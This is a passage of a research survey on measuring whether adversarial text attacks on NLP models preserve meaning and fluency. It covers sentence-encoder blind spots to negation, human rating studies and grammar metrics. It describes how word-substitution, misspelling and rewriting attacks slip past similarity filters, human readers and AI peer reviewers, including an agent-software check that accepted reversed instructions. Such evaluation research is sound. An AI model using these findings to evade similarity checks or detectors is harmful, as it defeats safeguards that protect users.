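The clearest way to test whether an encoder measures meaning is to reverse a sentence's meaning while changing little else. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that does this automatically. The program converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changes one part of it and generates a new sentence from the result. For example, it turned "But you need to get somebody like Warren to do it" into "But you don't need to get somebody like Warren to do it". A good encoder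 should place the original closer to a paraphrase, "You should find someone similar to Warren to handle it", than to the negated version.

The team kept only altered sentences that another model classified with high confidence as contradicting the original. Two annotators checked 200 pairs and agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them. The table shows how often 29 encoders placed the altered sentence at least as close to the original as the paraphrase.

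| Change | Encoder misled |
|---|---|
| A word replaced by its antonym | 30.96% |
| Negation added | 29.17% |
| Roles swapped ("the tiger bites the snake") | 20.84% |
| A detail removed | 10.33% |
| A word replaced by a broader one ("animal" for "snake") | 8.69% |

The encoders still did better than chance (50%). Their performance varied widely, and an encoder's rank on MTEB, a popular general benchmark, predicted it only moderately well.

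Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compares "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". People had rated the paraphrase as almost identical in meaning to the original, at 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine encoder versions gave the negation a higher cosine similarity to the original than they gave the paraphrase, and the ninth gave both 0.95.

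Cao then negated sentences from a large collection of pairs that people had rated for similarity. The cosine between a sentence and its negation was always between 0.6 and 1. For pairs rated as mostly equivalent (above 0.8), the encoders gave the paired sentence a higher cosine than the negation in about 77% of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation had the higher cosine about half the time. So encoders rate a negated sentence roughly as similar to the original as people rate a sentence with the same topic and some different details.

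An encoder isn't necessarily at fault if it gives a sentence and its negation similar vectors. A search engine should probably return both "the drug is safe" and "the drug is not safe" when someone asks about the drug's safety. Cao argues that the vectors contain information about negation but that it has too little weight, and gets better results by giving more weight to the dimensions that best separate paraphrases from negations.

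The study also shows why a cut-off chosen for one encoder can't be reused for another. For pairs that people rated as very different, most encoders gave cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave 0.6 to 1. A minimum of 0.6 would reject many of these pairs with most encoders but none with E5.

### Holding word overlap fixed

A complication in both studies is that negating a sentence usually changes one or two words, while a paraphrase may change nearly all of them. An encoder that scores the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase may not detect negation, or may detect it but be more sensitive to wording.

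*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) distinguishes between the two explanations. It audits software for AI agents that, like a sentence filter in an attack, uses a cosine cut-off to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. One check was meant to detect when a rewritten instruction no longer matched the original, and accepted any rewrite with a cosine of at least 0.60. Frias tested it on 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it accepted all of them. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.9608.

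For the main experiment, Frias measured word overlap as the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words in both together. In naturally written examples, reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original and faithful rewrites only about 0.06. The experiment therefore used four kinds of pair, so that neither meaning came with its own typical overlap. Based on the study-drug sentence, "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", the four could look like this:

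| | High word overlap | Low word overlap |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | Withhold the study drug from any patient who reports chest tightness | People complaining of a tight chest must not get the trial medicine |
| **Opposite decision** | Administer the study drug to any participant who reports chest tightness | People complaining of a tight chest should get the trial medicine |

Frias scored each encoder by the chance that a randomly chosen same-decision pair gets a higher cosine similarity than a randomly chosen opposite-decision pair. The score is 1 if the same-decision pair is always higher, 0.5 if the ranking is no better than chance, and 0 if the same-decision pair is always lower.

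Comparing only the top-right and bottom-left cells repeats the usual test of a distant paraphrase against a close reversal. Across nine encoder set-ups and two tasks, 13 of the 18 scores on this test were exactly 0 and the rest were at most 0.040, which made the encoders look far worse than chance. When Frias compared pairs within the same column, the scores for the same set-ups ranged from 0.440 to 0.815. The set-up used in the real product performed at about chance, scoring 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other.

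The audit thus provides evidence against the claim that encoders can't detect negation. Its clearest comparison was between complete reversals and paraphrases with the same overlap, about 0.72. The two best encoders, versions of BGE and mxbai, both scored about 0.90 on one task, and scored 0.79 and 0.82 on the other. This fits the results of *Sentence Smith*, in which encoders did much better on a set whose paraphrases shared most of their words with the original than on one whose paraphrases used different wording.

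The reply is encouraging mainly for filters on word-substitution attacks. Swapping in a synonym or an antonym leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged, so both swaps have the same word overlap with the original, and a well-chosen encoder might tell them apart. Filtering paraphrase attacks is harder, because a faithful paraphrase can score lower than a sentence whose meaning has been reversed by changing one word. Frias found that the best cut-off for pairs with high overlap differed from the best one for pairs with low overlap by 0.11 to 0.56, so no single cut-off suits both.

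Simple repairs did not work reliably. Frias tried a filter that combined word overlap with the cosine. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on faithful rewrites and on meaning-breaking ones) was 0.750 on one set of texts but only 0.533 on a set written separately, where guessing would give 0.5. A model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another scored 0.831 on the first set and also fell to 0.533 on the second. The stricter implication test described at the end of the previous section relies on the same kind of judgement, so it may be unreliable too.

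The product's check did worst on rewrites that changed "must" to "should" or altered a quantity, which it handled even less well than negation. A word-substitution attack could easily make either change.

The evidence is thin, however, because the experiment has only 80 pairs, ten in each cell for each of the two tasks, and a single annotator labelled them. Most of the individual results could be due to chance, and even the 0.90 for BGE has a confidence interval from 0.73 to 1.00. The general pattern is therefore more trustworthy than any encoder's exact score. One language model generated the sentences, which are short instructions about software or clinical trials, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment on film reviews or other typical targets of adversarial text.

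Scores that compare individual tokens may also be insensitive to negation. Frias cites a 2023 study that found this flaw in evaluation metrics learned from models like BERT. Some researchers now ask a language model whether two texts mean the same, but this method has its own problems.

### Encoder scores in the attack papers of 2026

Despite these results, new attack papers still report USE cosines as evidence that the attack preserved meaning. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-ATTACK*, write that the score "measures how well the perturbation preserves the original meaning". They attack BERT classifiers that judge whether a short statement follows from another text. Their altered statements have average cosines of 0.65 to 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.58 for TextFooler.

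This advantage may have little to do with meaning. The attack can include the USE score in its training reward, but the final version gave the score a weight of zero. It also changed only 3 to 5% of the text, while TextFooler changed 15 to 19%. In one example, it replaced the full stop after "people" with a "g", producing "peopleg". A reader would take that for a typo and still understand the sentence, but nothing in the encoder ensures that a typo lowers the score less than a change of meaning does.

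Karmakar, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *One Word is Enough*, push a passage up a search engine's ranking by adding or substituting a single word related to the query. They report cosines of 0.96 to 0.98, which they describe as high semantic similarity. An older attack that changes more words gets 0.85 to 0.89.

One would expect roughly these scores from the number of changed words alone. In one test, the older attack changed 12.3% of the text and had a reported cosine of 0.87, close to the 0.877 left after subtracting that share from 1. Subtracting the perturbation rate from 1 comes within about 0.03 of the cosine in 15 of the paper's 16 results. The cosine therefore adds little information beyond the edit count in this study, and a passage whose only new word was "not" could presumably have scored just as well.

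## Asking readers about meaning, label and signs of tampering

Automatic scores can miss a reversed meaning, so many studies also ask people to judge altered texts. The answers depend heavily on how researchers ask. In two studies of TextFooler, people's ratings of how well it preserved meaning came to 0.91 and roughly 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the wording of the question probably explains part of the gap.

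### How attack authors checked their own texts

The higher figure comes from Jin and colleagues, who built the attack. They tested 100 film-review sentences and 100 items from SNLI, a set of sentence pairs where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other. Two native English speakers did each task, after passing a test batch. To rate meaning, the speakers compared each altered sentence with its original and chose "similar" (1 point), "ambiguous" (0.5) or "dissimilar" (0). The averages were 0.91 for the reviews and 0.86 for SNLI. An average of 0.91 could mean that 9 sentences in 100 were rated dissimilar and the rest similar, or that 18 were rated ambiguous and none dissimilar.

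The judges also labelled a shuffled mix of original and altered texts. Their labels for the two versions agreed for 92% of the reviews and 85% of the SNLI items. Small changes in meaning are more likely to change the right answer in SNLI than in the reviews. For example, "a kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but "a girl is running" doesn't.

A panel of two was small but not unusual. Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 15 papers that introduced attacks and counted the people who judged the altered texts.

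| People who judged the texts | Attacks |
|---|---|
| None | FGA (a faster GeneticAttack), IGA (another genetic attack), DeepWordBug |
| 2 | TextFooler |
| 3 | HotFlip, BAE, BERT-Attack, SememePSO |
| 5 or 6 | Kuleshov's attack, CLARE, PWWS |
| 20 | GeneticAttack |
| 297 | TextBugger |
| Not stated | Two attacks |

Only six of these papers used readers to check both whether the label stayed the same and whether the text seemed natural. TextBugger, the only one of the six with a large panel, had readers judge the naturalness of individual words rather than whole sentences.

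Small panels are still common. *TextCloak* (2026), which alters texts so that others can't usefully train a model on them, had three people rate 20 texts per dataset. *LBA* (2026), a new word-substitution attack, asked ten volunteers to label 50 altered reviews from each of two collections. The volunteers correctly labelled 70.4% of the short reviews and 90.6% of the long ones, more than for any of the four older attacks in the comparison.

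The paper takes this as confirmation that LBA preserves meaning. This is hard to accept for the short reviews, because random guessing would get half of them right. The paper also gives no human score for unaltered reviews, so it is unclear how many of the wrong labels the attack caused and how many came from reviews that were already hard to label.

### "Similar" or "the same meaning"?

Readers could reasonably call "now worth seeing" and "not worth seeing" similar, but they would have to say no if asked whether the change preserves the meaning. Morris and colleagues argue that asking about similarity therefore gives synonym attacks better ratings than they deserve, since people tend to call two sentences similar if they share most of their words. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, the marketplace where they recruited their judges, offers a ready-made questionnaire with this wording, on a scale from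 "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar".

They instead asked workers how much they agreed with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning", from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Workers saw the two versions side by side in random order, with the differing characters highlighted. The team collected ten answers for each of 100 altered texts per combination of attack and dataset. TextFooler averaged 3.28, close to "not sure", and GeneticAttack averaged 2.70. Both are well below the team's proposed minimum average of 4.

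Dyrmishi and colleagues later asked much the same question on a four-point scale, so there are three ratings of TextFooler. The last column shows them rescaled so that 0 is the lowest possible answer and 1 is the highest.

| Study | Choices offered | Average | Converted to 0–1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues, film-review sentences | Similar, ambiguous, dissimilar | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Morris and colleagues, film-review sentences | Five degrees of agreement that the changes preserve the meaning | 3.37 | 0.59 |
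| Dyrmishi and colleagues, short reviews of films and services | Meaning preserved: no, somehow, almost, yes | 2.47 | 0.49 |

The wording of the question was one difference among several. Jin and colleagues' review sentences came from an attack on an older type of model, and the attack changed 15% of the words on average, compared with nearly a quarter in the texts in the last row. Highlighting the differences also makes a bad replacement easier to notice. Nobody put both questions to the same readers about the same texts, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown. Still, asking about similarity seems hard to justify when the claim is about meaning.

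Even "preserves the meaning" is open to interpretation. In a study of reworded sentences in many languages, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) therefore told its judges to answer "no" if the rewording flipped a negation, changed a number, a name or a relevant tense, reversed a comparison, swapped subject and object, or turned something like "must" into "may". Judges following such a list would catch most of the errors that sentence encoders miss.

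It also helps to let judges say how a text failed. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) reports how judges in a research competition sorted texts from an attack that fools misinformation detectors by replacing or deleting words. Only 7% had kept the original meaning, 63% had changed it and 30% were nonsense. A yes-or-no question would have combined the last two groups, though they probably have different causes. The team suspects that a masked language model supplied plausible words with the wrong meaning, and that deleting words broke the grammar. In the automatic evaluation, the attack's texts for the same task and target model averaged 0.84 on BLEURT similarity.

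### Showing one text or two

*PersonaFactory* (2026), a study of user messages rewritten in the style of different personas, shows judges a message next to its rewrite when they rate meaning. When they guess whether a person or a language model wrote a message, they see it alone, as a real reader would. Half the messages in this set are rewrites, and the other half are meant to be human-written.

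Showing texts one at a time doesn't stop judges from comparing an altered text with its original if the original appears a few screens later. Dyrmishi and colleagues made sure that nobody who judged an altered text on its own also saw its original in that part of the survey. Highlighting the changed words would also reveal the tampering that judges are asked to detect. It is useful when the question is about meaning, though, because a judge who overlooks a changed word will accept almost any substitution.

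The question about tampering needs careful wording too. If an attack swaps two words in a human-written review, "Did a human write this?" has no clear answer. Dyrmishi and colleagues told participants beforehand that computer-altered text means "a text altered automatically by a program by replacing some words with others". They didn't mention synonyms, so participants had no hint about what kind of replacement to look for.

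Raters should also score unaltered texts, because people don't give those perfect scores either. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), ten people used a slider from 1 to 100 to rate how likely a human would be to write each text. They saw each original together with two rewrites, in shuffled order. Texts rewritten to be hard to translate averaged 60, and the originals averaged 67. The rewriting therefore lowered the average by about 7 points, rather than the 40 that a comparison with the maximum score would suggest.

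### How many judges, and how well they agree

With a fixed budget, researchers can collect many opinions on a few texts or a few opinions on many. Morris and colleagues collected ten opinions per text. Dyrmishi and colleagues showed each of 378 participants nine texts from a pool of 3,168 altered texts, or about one reader per text. One reader per text is enough to estimate an attack's overall performance, and covering more texts makes the estimate less dependent on a few unusual ones. But a single reader's opinion can't establish whether a particular text is acceptable or show how much people disagree about it.

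The judges disagreed a lot. For each text, Morris and colleagues counted how many of the ten judges chose the most popular of the five answers. The average was 5.09, not much higher than the 3.8 or so expected if the judges had chosen at random. Some of the disagreement may only be between "agree" and "strongly agree", which this count treats like any other disagreement.

Many studies report kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If judges agree in a share *p*<sub>o</sub> of cases and would agree in a share *p*<sub>e</sub> by chance, then

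$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) had software engineers rate altered programming tasks, after a trial run and with a definition for each level of the scale. Kappa was 0.52 for meaning and 0.36 for naturalness. The paper calls this moderate agreement, but the usual rule of thumb starts "moderate" at 0.41, so the naturalness score falls short. The paper notes that people have different tastes in code, and the same is surely true of prose.

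*The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) accepts a method of rewriting texts if three people's ratings of 100 pairs average at least 3 out of 5. Because the threshold applies to the average, a method can pass even if a sizeable minority of its rewrites have lost the original meaning.

Some disagreement comes from carelessness. Morris and colleagues paid six cents per answer and screened workers by their records, admitting only those with more than 5,000 completed tasks and a success rate above 99%. They later recommended mixing in easy questions with known answers and rejecting the work of people who fail them, as Hauser and colleagues did in their study of single replacements. Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 178 people through LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and the rest through Prolific, a paid survey platform. They kept a Prolific participant's answers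 only if that person passed two attention checks.

### What 378 readers said about nine attacks

The survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues covers more attacks and more questions than any of the earlier ones. All the texts were short reviews of films, restaurants and other services, with at most 50 words, and all the altered versions had fooled DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The questionnaire had three parts:

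- **Texts on their own.** Each person saw five altered and five unaltered texts in random order. They labelled each one positive or negative, rated how clear its meaning was from 1 to 4, and said whether a human had written it or a computer had altered it. Anyone who chose "computer-altered" then marked the words that seemed changed.
- **Finding a known number of words.** Each person saw four more altered texts, was told how many words had changed, and had to pick exactly that many.
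- **Comparison.** The same four texts appeared next to their originals, and people rated whether the meaning had survived.

Participants also answered questions about grammar. The table gives the other results. Its first four numeric columns are percentages, and the last two are average ratings out of 4.

| Attack | Right label | Suspected | Altered words found, number unknown | Altered words found, number given | Clarity | Meaning preserved |
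|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4 | 50.6 | 35.1 | 45.3 | 2.64 | 1.70 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 44.3 | 2.40 | 2.07 |
| CLARE | 55.4 | 55.9 | 45.4 | 39.4 | 2.88 | 1.70 |
| FGA | 84.2 | 46.5 | 47.5 | 46.3 | 3.06 | 2.67 |
| IGA | 87.5 | 59.1 | 53.2 | 57.8 | 2.70 | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov's attack | 86.8 | 63.9 | 57.6 | 65.9 | 2.71 | 2.09 |
| SememePSO | 63.5 | 68.5 | 46.7 | 54.7 | 2.34 | 1.99 |
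| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 50.3 | 63.7 | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 45.0 | 54.7 | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| **All altered texts** | **71.86** | **60.33** | **45.28** | **52.38** | **2.60** | **2.11** |
| **Unaltered texts** | **88.78** | **21.43** | – | – | **3.44** | – |

Readers gave the wrong label to 28.14% of the altered texts and 11.22% of the unaltered ones, so the attacks account for roughly 17 percentage points of the errors on altered texts. The paper presents the full 28.14% as the share of texts whose perceived class the attacks changed. For four attacks (FGA, IGA, Kuleshov's and TextFooler), the error rate did not differ significantly from that for unaltered text. Readers labelled texts from BAE and CLARE barely more accurately than chance.

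BAE shows why asking readers one question isn't enough. Readers suspected tampering in its texts less often than in those of any other attack except FGA, so a study of tampering alone would have ranked it near the top. Yet it shares last place for both label and meaning. Its replacements come from a masked language model, so they can fit the sentence and still reverse its meaning.

Readers tended to suspect tampering more often when they found an altered text less clear. They suspected 86.8% of the altered texts they rated least clear but only 25.5% of those they rated very clear, not far above the 21.43% for unaltered texts. An attack that produced only very clear texts might therefore raise little suspicion, but the causal direction isn't certain, because readers who had already noticed something odd may have rated the text less clear as a result.

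### Finding the altered words

When readers didn't know how many words had changed, they found 45.28% of them, but this average covers only texts they had already called computer-altered. Counting the other texts as zero lowers it to about 27%. Readers could also mark as many words as they liked, so someone who marked every word would score 100%.

Telling readers how many words were altered solves the second problem and gives a clear chance level. Judging by the paper's breakdown of the texts, the attack altered between 20 and 25% of the words in this part of the survey, so a reader who picked words at random would, on average, find 20 to 25% of the altered ones. Readers found 52.38%, at least twice the chance level, but they still missed nearly half the altered words even though they knew an attack had altered the texts.

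### More changes and better English

Texts with more altered words raised more suspicion, were less clear and preserved less of the meaning. The number of changes had no measurable effect on how often readers gave the right label, or on the share of altered words they found. The result for labels may be because one badly chosen word can reverse the verdict of a short review, and ten harmless ones can leave it unchanged.

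Dyrmishi and colleagues deliberately sampled texts with different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words, which affects how far the averages apply to ordinary attacks. More than a quarter of the answers in the first part concern texts with over 35% of the words changed. Attackers who stop at the first version that works will often change much less, so their texts should be suspected less than 60% of the time. The amount of change also affects the ranking of the attacks, since FGA and IGA never change more than 20% of the words. FGA's low suspicion rate may be due as much to that limit as to its choice of words.

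The participants included 136 native or bilingual speakers of English, 183 with professional proficiency and 59 with limited working proficiency. Each group labelled 71 to 73% of the altered texts correctly. Native or bilingual speakers rated meaning preservation lower than those with limited working proficiency did (2.15 against 2.26).

The professional group suspected 64.6% of the altered texts, compared with 57.0% for native speakers and 54.8% for those with limited proficiency. The paper describes this as higher accuracy, but it reports the groups' answers only for altered texts. The professionals could also have scored higher because they were quicker to suspect any text. Ruling this out would require knowing how often each group suspected unaltered texts.

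### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, offers a standard measure for this. Let *H* be the hit rate, the share of altered texts that readers suspect, and *F* the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered texts that they suspect. The sensitivity is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the curve below it. The idea is that every text strikes the reader as odd to some degree, and the reader suspects it if the oddness passes a personal limit. A warier reader has a lower limit, which raises both *H* and *F* but leaves *d*′ unchanged. A *d*′ of 0 means that altered texts seem no odder than unaltered ones. A *d*′ of 1 means that they seem odder by one standard deviation on average. The formula assumes that oddness follows a normal curve with the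 same spread for both kinds of text.

Morris and colleagues showed workers original film-review sentences and versions altered by TextFooler, and asked whether each was real or computer-altered. The researchers used only this collection because long texts take too much time to judge. Workers judged 69.2% of all the sentences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. They correctly identified 570 of the 1,000 altered sentences and mistook 186 of the 1,000 originals for altered ones.

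Neither paper calculates *d*′, but it follows from the published figures:

| Study | Hits | False alarms | Calculation | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 57.0% | 18.6% | 0.176 − (−0.893) | 1.07 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 60.33% | 21.43% | 0.262 − (−0.792) | 1.05 |

The results match closely even though the studies used different sets of attacks, recruited people differently and took place years apart. In the larger survey, *d*′ for individual attacks ranges from 0.70 for FGA to 1.27 for SememePSO. With a *d*′ of about 1.05, a reader given one altered and one unaltered review should pick out the altered one about 77% of the time. People can therefore detect these attacks in short reviews, but far from reliably, even when they know what to look for.

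### When altered texts are rare

Morris and colleagues also report that when workers called a text computer-altered, they were right 75.4% of the time. The figure is this high only because half of the texts were altered. Outside a survey, altered texts are usually much rarer. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 reviews on a website are altered and that readers behave as they did in this survey. They would suspect 57 of the altered reviews and 1,841 (18.6%) of the 9,900 genuine ones. They would therefore be right about only 3% of the 1,898 reviews they suspected.

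This table, again calculated from the published hit and false-alarm rates, shows what share of readers' suspicions would be right.

| Share of texts that are altered | Rates from Morris and colleagues | Rates from Dyrmishi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 74% |
| 10% | 25% | 24% |
| 1% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Real readers who rarely meet altered text would presumably raise their limit, since they have little reason to suspect a fifth of everything they read. But with the same *d*′ of 1.07, readers who suspected only 1% of genuine reviews would catch only about 10% of the altered ones. If 1% of reviews were altered, just over nine in ten of their suspicions would still be wrong.

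A moderator who relied on readers' reports would therefore either investigate mostly false alarms or miss most of the attacks. But a fake review is still less useful to the attacker if 60% of its readers distrust it, even if they also distrust many genuine reviews.

### Looking for changes in research papers

Nearly all of these results come from texts of a few dozen words. *Breaking the Reviewer*, a 2025 study of attacks on AI peer reviewers, provides a useful check on much longer texts. It gave 31 master's and doctoral students two tasks. They first saw a clean paper and an altered one and had to say which was altered. They then saw a single altered paper, were told the type of attack, and had to find the affected paragraph. In both tasks they could answer that they couldn't tell.

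| Attack | What it does | Picked the right paper | Couldn't tell | Found the paragraph | Couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | Misspells words | 62% | 55% | 96% | 14% |
| PuncAttack | Inserts punctuation, as in "c&onjunction" | 88% | 41% | 69% | 10% |
| TextFooler | Replaces words | 63% | 45% | 26% | 7% |
| BERT-Attack | Replaces words | 50% | 72% | 8% | 10% |
| StyleAdv | Rewrites sentences in a biblical style | 73% | 24% | 21% | 34% |

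Some of these pairs add up to more than 100%, so the accuracy figures must leave out the people who couldn't tell. All the pairs are consistent with 29 respondents. If that is the number, only eight people chose a paper in the BERT-Attack test, and four were right. The 50% is therefore weak evidence that readers are reduced to guessing. The 72% who couldn't tell is more informative.

More than half of the students couldn't tell which paper contained the misspellings, but once they knew to look for misspelled words, nearly everyone who named a paragraph found the right one. Knowing that an attack had replaced words helped much less, because a replacement word looks normal unless one reads the sentence closely.

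The paper attributes BERT-Attack's success to replacements that preserve the meaning, but its own example suggests otherwise. The attack changed "implicit relation discovery" to "explicit relation discovery", which is hard to spot because it reads naturally, but it means the opposite. The students only had to find the changes, not judge whether the papers still made the same claims.

### Choosing between two altered versions

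Rating scales are hard to use consistently, since one person may give a 3 where another gives a 4. Asking readers to compare two altered versions of the same text avoids this problem. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024), in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, used such a comparison to evaluate an attack called TREPAT. TREPAT prompts a language model to rephrase a passage, splits the result into small changes and applies them until a misinformation detector's classification changes.

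Two linguists judged 350 cases, with a quarter judged by both. Each case showed the original text and two altered versions, one by TREPAT and one by the best older attack, usually a form of BERT-Attack. The versions were in random order with the changes highlighted. For meaning and for naturalness separately, the linguists chose the better version, "both" or "neither", and were told to pick a winner even if the difference was small. The table shows how often they preferred TREPAT in cases with a clear choice.

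| Kind of text | Better at preserving meaning | More natural |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda in news articles | 63.6% | 52.5% |
| Claims with evidence, for fact-checking | 65.8% | 40.5% |
| Rumours in Twitter threads | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Strongly partisan news | 75.0% | 59.4% |

An example in the guidelines shows why the linguists had to answer two questions. One attack replaced "destroy" with "save" in a sentence about people who want to destroy Israel, and the other replaced it with "knock". "Save" reverses the meaning even though it reads more naturally than "knock", which sounds wrong but stays closer to the original. Under the guidelines, the linguists also had to weigh a change by the purpose of the text. A changed number, for example, is more serious in a fact-checking claim than in a partisan article.

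When both linguists made a clear choice about the same case, they agreed 75% of the time on meaning and 63% on naturalness. With two options, they would agree about 50% of the time by chance, so kappa would be roughly 0.50 for meaning and 0.26 for naturalness. These values are close to those for the programming tasks, which suggests that naturalness is harder to agree on whether people use a scale or choose between two options. Because agreement on naturalness was so low, TREPAT's narrow leads on it for propaganda and rumours are weak evidence.

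A comparison also doesn't show whether the better attack is acceptable. One of the original texts reads "sleipnir has eight legs", about the horse in Norse myth. BERT-Attack changed "eight legs" to "six legs", and TREPAT changed it to "eight hooves!" TREPAT's version is clearly closer in meaning, but a reader might still suspect that someone had altered it. Judging whether an attack is acceptable still requires rating its output against a fixed standard, with unaltered texts included.

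## Judging grammaticality with software and with readers

Readers often disagree about whether a text sounds natural. Grammar should be easier to judge because programs can check its rules, but the usual programs measure different things and miss errors that readers notice.

### Grammar, fluency and perplexity

A text is grammatical if it follows the rules of its language, and fluent if it reads smoothly. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts the text. "Gargantuan character interaction" breaks no rule, but it isn't fluent and its perplexity is probably high. "There's two good scenes" breaks the rule that verb and noun must agree, but it reads smoothly, and its perplexity may be low because the pattern is probably common in the model's training data.

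Some studies combine grammar and fluency in a single rating. *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025), which attacks models that classify linked documents, had three students rate "coherence, fluency, grammar" together on a scale from 1 to 5. It is unclear how to rate a grammatically perfect sentence that makes no sense on that scale. *SentAttack* (2026), an attack on search systems, asks a language model to rate fluency, but all five levels of its scale refer to errors. A stilted sentence without errors could get a 3, as could a smooth sentence with a small error.

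### LanguageTool

LanguageTool checks a text against thousands of hand-written rules for English. One rule flags "to" followed by a verb that isn't in its base form, as in "want to knew". LanguageTool also uses statistics to find rare word sequences, and perplexity to find commonly confused words.

A grammar checker can flag a real error but misidentify its cause. TextFooler changed "A grating, emaciated flick" to "A grates, lanky flick". LanguageTool reported an article before a plural and suggested "a grate" or "a gratis", but the error arose because the attack had replaced the adjective "grating".

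Morris and colleagues note that a rule-based checker also has trouble parsing some of the Rotten Tomatoes sentences, because they are all in lower case with spaces around the punctuation. LanguageTool wouldn't be expected to flag a badly chosen word where the grammar permits it, as in "some clever smithereens".

### Classifiers trained on acceptability judgements

A second kind of program learns from examples. The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA) contains sentences, mostly from linguistics books and articles, that experts have marked as acceptable or unacceptable. A classifier trained on CoLA estimates the probability that a new sentence is acceptable. It can detect errors that no rule covers, but it doesn't show where they are. It may also penalise correct text that differs from its training sentences, such as a film review without a main verb ("a ho-hum affair, always watchable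 yet hardly memorable").

*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* uses both kinds of program to train a model that rewrites texts. The CoLA classifier's probability *p* becomes a reward of 2*p* − 1. For LanguageTool, the reward depends on the number of errors *e*:

$$r = \max\big(-2,\; 1 - 2\log(1 + e)\big)$$

The reward is 1 for a text without errors, −0.39 for one error and −2 for four or more. Neither formula uses the original text, so the model can also earn a reward by correcting mistakes that were already there. LanguageTool's count fell from 3.45 errors per text to 1.36, but human raters saw only a small change in grammaticality.

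Good scores for grammar don't guarantee good writing either. When training continued for too long, the most common word pair in the rewritten texts became "high high", which appeared 1,965 times, even though both grammar rewards were still in place.

### Perplexity

A language model reads a text from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (2026), a study of attacks that tamper with a model's training, defines perplexity in the usual way, with logarithms. For a text of *T* tokens with probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>T</sub>, the definition is equivalent to

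$$\text{PPL} = \left(\frac{1}{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_T}\right)^{1/T}$$

If every token has a probability of 1/10, the perplexity is 10. Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0025, and the perplexity is (1/0.0025)<sup>1/4</sup> ≈ 4.5. If an attack replaces the third token with one with a probability of 0.001, and the other probabilities stay the same, the perplexity rises to about 14.1. In a text of 200 tokens, the same replacement would raise it by only 2.3%. Perplexity has the same weakness as sentence similarity, because one bad word hardly affects the score of a long text.

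Perplexity penalises rare names and technical terms even when they are correct, and rewards predictable wording even when it is wrong. *Reliability Crisis of Reference-free Metrics for Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) exploits this in an attack on Scribendi, a score for grammar-correction systems that rewards lower perplexity. Replacing one word with a more predictable one can earn the full score of 1 without correcting anything, as long as the sentence stays close enough to the original to pass Scribendi's similarity check.

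Attack papers still report perplexity. *LBA* computes it with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and also reports the increase in grammatical errors. In one of its tests, giving an older attack more queries cut the share of changed words from 25% to 16%. Perplexity also fell, from 344 to 229, as did the measure of added errors, from 2.31 to 1.52. Since all three fell together, perplexity and added errors may mostly reflect how many words were changed.

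*Led to Mislead* (2026) reports grammar counts, perplexity and acceptability scores for documents altered to rank higher in search results. The altered documents have perplexities of 42 to 45, compared with 45.1 for the original collection. These values can't be compared with those in *LBA*, because perplexity depends on the language model and the kind of text. Comparing the altered documents with the originals is useful, but a slightly lower perplexity doesn't mean the attack improved the grammar.

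### Errors present and errors added

An error in an altered text may have been in the original, so an evaluator has to count the errors in both versions to measure an attack's effect on grammar.

Using LanguageTool, Morris and colleagues found more grammatical errors than in the original in 50% of TextFooler's texts and 32% of GeneticAttack's. For TextFooler, the share was 52.8% for full film reviews and 61.2% for Yelp reviews, but only 28.3% for film-review sentences and 20.1% to 26.7% for two collections of sentence pairs. Long texts usually need more changes, and each change can introduce an error.

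The attacks also introduced errors that people rarely make. The table lists seven patterns that LanguageTool found at least ten times as often in 3,115 altered texts as in their originals.

| Pattern | Originals | Altered texts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To" before a verb that isn't in its base form | 2 | 123 | "want to knew" |
| A pronoun directly before an "-ing" form | 3 | 112 | "while we wanting" |
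| "A" or "an" before a plural | 20 | 294 | "a grates, lanky flick" |
| The wrong verb form after "can't" and similar words | 25 | 328 | "i can't compares" |
| A noun directly after a pronoun | 6 | 73 | "it game" |
| No verb after "can" and similar words | 4 | 46 | "we can appreciative it" |
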